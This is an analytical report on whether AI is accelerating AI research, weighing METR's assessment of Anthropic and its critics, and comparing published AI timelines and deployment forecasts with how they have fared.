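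Part of the rise could also be a single jump. Mowshowitz concedes that, on public models alone, one can argue that capability jumped with Mythos and then grew at its old rate, but the unreleased models make that view hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos fits quite well if growth afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the speed-up look larger.

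Most of the METR team settled on a speed-up of about two times, but some members disagreed. Some speed-up therefore looks likely, but the figure of two is much less certain. Even Greenblatt, who follows this closely, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and calls this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on the cause.

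Anthropic's redactions make the attribution even harder for outsiders to judge than the speed-up. The company said it redacted information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. Full publication might not have ended the argument, since METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

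The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as the threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company reaches the threshold if capabilities grow, or it expects them to grow, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

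### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. The argument runs as follows:

1. *Training compute is one source of progress.* A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Better methods act as "compute multipliers". If AI speeds up only the discovery of better methods, that part has to more than double for the total to double. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
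2. *Labour is one input to discovering methods.* Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With experiment compute on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. *Ideas get harder to find.* Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so each new one takes more work. The speed-up of labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps tenfold.

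The factor in step 1 depends on how much of the original progress came from better methods. Suppose half came from methods and half from growth in training compute. If compute grows as before, methods have to contribute three times as much for total progress to double (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2). If methods originally contributed two thirds, they have to contribute 2.5 times as much.

In Cotra's account, a tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passed in the outside world. That is a much larger gain than having ten times the staff, because large teams waste effort on coordination. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a similar test in the spring. A claim of fourfold productivity should mean that the company would gladly give up the AI if its technical staff could instead fit four hours of work into every hour.

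Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold in October. That agreement supports the argument only slightly, because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

The estimate is also sensitive to the weight given to labour in step 2. If that weight were 0.3 instead of 0.5, doubling the rate of discovery would take ten times as much labour, and tripling it would take about 39 times as much. A critic could take such an absurd figure as a sign that something besides labour sped up the research.

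METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measures one link in this chain more directly. In this small pilot, participants spent eight hours speeding up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Fable 5, released in June. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up over a model four months older. The task had a single, easily measured goal, so the pilot provides little evidence about choosing what to research, but it doesn't rely on self-reports.

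### Whether the loop keeps accelerating

Cotra's larger worry is that the speed-up compounds, as faster researchers build better AI that speeds them up further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this from the claim that AI will soon be able to do all AI research. METR's findings moved Davidson strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards.

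Suppose the supply of chips is fixed and the first doubling of capability takes eight months. Each doubling makes research faster by some factor, but it also increases the work needed for the next doubling. Later doublings will take less than eight months if research speed grows by a larger factor than the work does, and more if it grows by a smaller one.

| Research gets faster by | Each doubling takes more work by | Months for five successive doublings |
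|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3 |
| 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 8, 10, 12.5, 15.6, 19.5 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months, so some other limit would have to take effect. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI helps with the research throughout.

Davidson divides the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings reveal about each:

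- *From capability to research labour.* A moderate rise in index scores brought a large increase in useful labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
- *From labour to total research effort.* More labour helps less if experiments have to wait for chips. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without hitting that limit, which rules out the strictest versions of the objection. Davidson still thinks chips could become the constraint a little later, and that some improvements may appear only in larger training runs than a company can afford.
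- *From effort to capability.* Some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier to make, as when reinforcement learning began to work. Davidson revises this link upwards only a little.

Anyone who accepts that progress sped up has to treat at least one of these links as stronger. A sceptic who doubts AI's contribution therefore has to believe that progress became easier. But such gains may not last, because developers can only scale up reinforcement learning from almost nothing once. Davidson concludes that it "still could go either way", and expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if progress never accelerates after that.

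### Experiments need chips

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) is the most direct challenge to METR's attribution. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in the compute researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers can test ten ideas in the time one used to take has good reason to give them more chips.

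Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45*

If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies experiment compute by the same factor, progress also rises by that factor, with 55% of the increase due to labour and 45% to compute. Of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, 44 percentage points would then be due to AI and 36 to the extra chips. One METR interviewee described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

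Tadepalli acknowledges that this calculation assumes each additional chip costs the company the same. In practice, the company has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If the cost of an extra unit rose 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute, a sensible company would add much less of it, and AI's share would return to about 80%.

It is also unclear how to divide credit for the speed-up between AI and chips. Without capable AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra chips, so AI may have caused the whole speed-up even if part of it came through the chips. Tadepalli's argument still changes the outlook, because if each increase in labour needs a matching increase in chips, the loop can run only as fast as the company can obtain chips, and regulators could slow it by limiting compute for research.

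It also weakens two of the inferences above. Davidson ruled out strict bottlenecks on the grounds that labour had sped up and compute had not. If experiment compute also sped up, that evidence disappears. Cotra's squaring assumes that experiments kept to their earlier trend. If they grew in step with labour, researchers would need to be only two to three times as productive, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

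That lower figure agrees with Thomas Kwa's estimate, in a METR note (2026), of how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code could raise researchers' overall productivity. Researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results, and this work becomes the constraint as coding gets faster. If more code is a poor substitute for this other work, coding has to be at least 23 times faster to produce eight times the code, but researchers become only 2.75 times as productive overall. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

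Put into Cotra's model, with better methods supplying half of all progress, a factor of 2.75 gives very different results depending on the chips:

| Experiment compute | Speed-up in discovering methods | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on its old path | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Grows in step with labour | 2.75 | 1.9 |

The second result equals METR's central estimate. The exact match is a coincidence, since Kwa's figure covers one quarter and METR's covers a year, and the result would be lower if ideas became harder to find. But it shows that labour a few times as productive, with a matching increase in chips, could have doubled progress without a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

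Better data on chips would narrow the range more than another staff poll would. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how companies allocate their computing power, how much research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. Outsiders could test Tadepalli's claim if they could see the computing power used for experiments separately and over time.

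### Fast inside, slow outside

If feedback inside a company halves its capability doubling time from 7 months to 3.5, while ordinary unsupervised use still trails research by two years, the public will see systems improve at the old pace for those two years. An observer who looked only at hospitals and purchasing departments would miss the speedup, even as the gap between research models and the systems in ordinary use grew from 11-fold to about 115-fold.

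Secret models need not explain much of that difference, although companies now withhold some models. Two of the unreleased models in METR's graph share a date with a public one, and dprkay put their lead at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Anthropic's advantage came more from using each model immediately. Its researchers are skilled at using AI, a program can score much of their work, and a failed experiment harms nobody outside the company. These conditions make an AI company's own research close to the best case for all three lags.

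Even there, people still do the research and supervise the AI that speeds up their work. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life".

Fast internal research can also slow public deployment, because both need the same chips. If experiments become more valuable, a company may leave less computing capacity for customers, who then face higher prices or tighter usage limits. The effect would be strongest for long-running agents, which use the most computing power per task.

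Much of the acceleration may also never reach the public. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely scores on these tasks track broader abilities. Better scores may do little to help a driverless car handle a construction zone or an AI system make a purchasing manager's unwritten judgements. If the gains carry over, then with a two-year lag, an acceleration that began in October 2025 should become visible in ordinary workplaces from about the end of 2027.

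## What forecasts have said about deployment, and how they have fared

Few published forecasts of new AI capabilities also estimate how long those capabilities will take to reach ordinary workplaces. Most give only the date when the first system will have a capability, often inside the company that builds it, and readers easily mistake that for the date when it will be in everyday use.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates three events that forecasts tend to merge: a capability first exists, then widely used products include it, and later it measurably affects jobs, productivity or security. Two forecasts can therefore both be right if one predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and the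 other predicts no major effect on employment before 2045.

### The AI Futures Project

The best-known recent dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. According to the group's *Our first project*, AI agents arrive by 2026, AI automates all coding in early 2027, and an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves itself, follows late that year.

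The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median for AGI at the time as 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's as 2031. Scott Alexander, another co-author, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat AI 2027 as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

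The AI 2027 scenario makes a narrow assumption about deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. The scenario challenges the first kind, on the grounds that smarter researchers get more out of the same chips. An AI company could therefore automate its own coding on schedule while most hospitals operated as before.

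In December 2025 the group published a more careful model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The model extends METR's time horizons to a guessed threshold, then adjusts for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own help with research. After adding their own judgement, Kokotajlo put the median at 2030 and Lifland put it at mid-2032. Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of a date after 2085.

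With Lifland's parameters, the new model's date was up to five years later than the old one's. Disappointing growth in time horizons explained only about 0.6 years of the difference. Most of the rest came from changes to the model, which now accounted for diminishing returns to research and limited computing power for experiments. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would speed up research.

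The dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a simpler method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that the factor was 2, that full automation corresponds to 20, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching full automation in May 2028.

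Two other methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. One extrapolates revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that customers will keep adopting new models at a similar rate, since otherwise revenue would stop tracking capability so closely. The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three methods.

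*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also settled that the group's dates are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, although their supplementary material implied the opposite. Such forecasts are hard to score if companies or governments do slow development, because events that happen later than forecast would not count against them.

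### The November update

In November the group changed its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All the forecasters now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts are conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, and both concern what AI will be able to do, not how widely it will be used. Even if the chance of AI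 able to do all white-collar work before 2028 is 50%, the chance that offices will have handed over their work to it by then could be much smaller.

Several simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These dates rely on METR's estimate or on reports from Anthropic's staff, so they are not independent, and an error in either source would affect several of them.

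The update may also attribute too much of the surprise to errors in the model. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and an uncertain measurement suggests it has happened, either the model or the measurement could be wrong. METR's own range of reasonable estimates began at 1.1, which would have differed little from the August model's forecast.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) drops the time horizon altogether. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which could move its automated coder from 2028 to 2049 on its own. METR's model has eight. It assumes that people become the bottleneck on whatever work AI cannot do. If AI automates a fraction *f* of research tasks, then

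*speed-up in labour = 1 ÷ (1 − f)*

METR assumed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of AI research in January 2026. The fraction then rises along an S-curve as *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. Research labour is twice as productive at 50% automation and a hundred times as productive at 99%.

The slope of this curve largely determines the date. Successive equal steps along it raise automation from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, and METR guessed that each step requires multiplying effective compute by between 4.5 and 67. With a middle value of 17, and effective compute growing at the model's initial rate of 13-fold a year, each step takes 1.1 years. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 steps, or about five years. In METR's simulations, where growth rates also change, the median date is 2032.

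The model makes intentionally cautious assumptions, such as that automation never reaches 100% and that AI never develops a separate talent for choosing what to research. METR still concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The author spent about 15 hours on the work and puts little weight on the exact year. Nobody can test the model on earlier data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

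In the model, AI takes over each task as soon as it can, so there is no release, adoption or autonomy lag. This is a fair approximation inside an AI company but a poor one for a bank. The model also leaves out effects on the wider economy.

### Surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They treat full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the 69-year gap a sort of deployment lag.

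This reading is doubtful because the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, when they forecast the automation of whole occupations. A machine that outperforms people at every task could also do every job, so the gap mostly reflects the wording of the questions. A survey a year earlier had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

On Metaculus, a platform that combines predictions from many forecasters, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to define AGI by checkable criteria, and these set a lower bar than many common definitions. Its good record on short-term questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on dates decades away.

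In the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, published in November 2025, the median expert expected AI's effects on society to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century" by 2040. AI could hardly have effects on that scale without wide use, so the forecast also covers deployment.

| Forecast | Event | Assumption about deployment | Date or chance |
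|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI automates all coding at an AI company | The company uses its models at once | Early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | The same | The same | Medians of 2030 and mid-2032 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research | AI takes over each task once it can | Median of 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | No deliberate slowdown, no lag before use | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
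| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's criteria | None | Median of 2033 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Feasibility only | Median of 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | AI is a "technology of the century" | Wide use | By 2040 |

### The dispute about diffusion

Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three main points of dispute, along with whether current methods can reach AGI and how fast capability would grow afterwards. The "scaling maximalists" they describe expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s and think it will diffuse rapidly. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date for AGI but expect economic transformation in the 2040s or later. People who think AGI needs new methods expect it anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or beyond.

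Besides the familiar arguments about installation, regulation and reorganisation, Sarma and colleagues say that competition could push firms to adopt AI quickly and that opposition from workers and the public could slow adoption.

Current data do little to settle this dispute. A study of Denmark found minimal labour-market effects through early 2024, which sceptics can read as slow diffusion and their opponents as the usual delay before firms reorganise around a new technology. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute may stay open until far more capable systems meet the same barriers. That seems a little too pessimistic, because comparisons of one system under different rules, or of workers who do the same task, can already show how much of a delay comes from something other than capability.

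### Forecasts that have come due

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the August update put the pace at 70% to 90%. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of the trajectory they had intended to publish, but at 66% of the pace of the one they published by mistake.

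The table also includes well-known promises about driverless cars. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would experience them within five years. General Motors told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in 2019. In April 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

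| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Survey of forecasters: the same test by the end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| Cotra: time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February | Probably too slow |
| AI Futures Project: AI speeds up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026 | Under 4% | About 1.7 times | Too slow, if METR is right |
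| Expert panel: AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | 30% to 81% | Solved in September 2026 | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Survey of forecasters: AI companies' combined revenue in 2025 | About half the true figure | Twice the forecast | Too slow |
| Google: the public can ride in driverless cars | By 2017 | 2020, near Phoenix | Too fast |
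| General Motors: driverless taxi service | 2019 | 2022, in San Francisco | Too fast |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis | 2020 | A small service in 2025, with safety monitors | Too fast |

**Capability forecasts for 2025 were mostly too fast, while those for 2026 look too slow.** Greenblatt, for example, had thought an eight-hour time horizon possible by August 2025, but no model reached it by then. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and growth at the long-run rate would take that to about 35 hours by December. If the model's true horizon was at the bottom of METR's interval, the same growth would give only about 15 hours. METR has warned about measurements above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score Cotra's forecast precisely.

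The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was further off. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the panel's results came out. If the chance per year is constant, 81% by the end of 2040 implies a 9% chance within those ten months, and 30% implies 2%. The speed therefore probably surprised even the experts at the optimistic end.

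**Forecasts about agents at work were partly right.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Reflections* (January 2025) that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents did join the workforce in programming. By September 2025, Claude Code was earning at an annual rate of more than $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. A material change in what companies produce is hard to find in their results. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on profit has not grown.

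*AI 2027* did better here because it separated two kinds of agent. It predicted that coding and research agents would begin to change those professions in 2025, while general personal assistants that order food or fill in spreadsheets would struggle to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both predictions broadly correct. The largest error was predicting a much bigger rise in public attention than their chosen survey shows.

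Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance under a more precise definition. METR found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, which suggests that powerful AI will arrive later than Anthropic forecast, though perhaps not as late as Redwood's estimate implied.

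### Whether the errors have a pattern

The driverless car promises and the Millennium Prize forecast fit the claim people sometimes make that forecasters expect capability too late and deployment too early, but the 2025 benchmark and revenue forecasts contradict it.

The scores are also far from independent. The three forecasts that were too slow for 2026 may all have missed the same acceleration, and the driverless car companies faced much the same technical problem. The table contains perhaps four separate tests: capability in 2025, capability in 2026, AI revenue and driverless cars. Even if all four had fitted the saying, chance alone would produce that result one time in sixteen.

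Brin, Musk and General Motors also had products to promote, unlike the survey forecasters who underestimated revenue. A chief executive's optimistic forecast is weak evidence of how an independent panel would have done on the same question.

Older forecasts of general AI don't settle whether such forecasts tend to be too early or too late. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive in 2010, which was too early. The forecast on Metaculus has moved from 2070 to 2033, which suggests that its users now consider their earlier forecasts far too late. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later, from 2027 to 2030, between late 2022 and late 2025, before his forecasts moved earlier again.

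A narrower pattern fits the cases better. Forecasters underestimated how quickly people would pay for AI that they supervise, and companies expected driverless cars to carry the public sooner than they did. Both errors would follow if people underestimate the speed of adoption and the length of the autonomy lag. With so few cases, this is only a hypothesis. The best test would be to ask the same forecasters when people will pay to use a given system under supervision and when it will operate without supervision.

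### From a capability date to a date for use

A forecaster can turn a capability date into a deployment date by stating exactly what counts as deployment and adding a range for each lag. The example below illustrates the method with rough guesses as inputs.

Take the date by which half of American firms with more than 100 employees let an agent check and pay small supplier invoices without a person approving each payment. Suppose a typical invoice takes a clerk 15 minutes. Firms will accept 99% success, because the sums are small and they can usually recover an overpayment.

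**Capability.** On the three reliability curves described earlier, the horizon for 99% success was between 50 seconds and 14 minutes in May 2026. If it doubles every 131 days, it reaches 15 minutes between June 2026 and November 2027. Those horizons come from software tasks, and invoice processing may be messier, so the example uses a later range of December 2026 to December 2028.

**Release.** Recent training methods took four to eight months to reach a product.

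A firm needs about 300 error-free invoices to show that a system is 99% reliable, which takes three months at 100 invoices a month. A cautious firm might wait two years before letting the system work autonomously, especially if it had to restart the test with each new model.

The internet took five years to reach about 40% of people, and the personal computer took twelve. Firms may behave differently, but five and twelve years are reasonable low and high estimates of how long adoption takes.

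| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can do the work | December 2026 | December 2028 |
| A product is on sale | April 2027 | August 2029 |
| The first firms stop approving payments | July 2027 | August 2031 |
| Half of firms have stopped | April 2032 | August 2043 |

In the fast case, later adopters rely on the experience of earlier ones, so the autonomy lag adds nothing to the five years of adoption. In the slow case, firms supervise the agent for two years after they adopt it.

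The steps are unlikely to all go fast or all go slowly. If each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value and the steps are independent, taking the square root of the sum of the squared half-widths gives a narrower combined 80% range, roughly March 2034 to September 2041. The steps are probably not independent, because a more capable agent would also be easier to install and trust, so the true range should be somewhat wider.

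Adoption accounts for seven of the roughly eleven years between the fast and slow cases, and capability for only two. If AI able to automate all white-collar work arrived in December 2027, the slow case would end one year earlier, in August 2042. The date would change far more if such an AI also shortened adoption. If invoice agents spread as fast as ChatGPT did among individuals, in two years instead of five, the fast case would end in April 2029.
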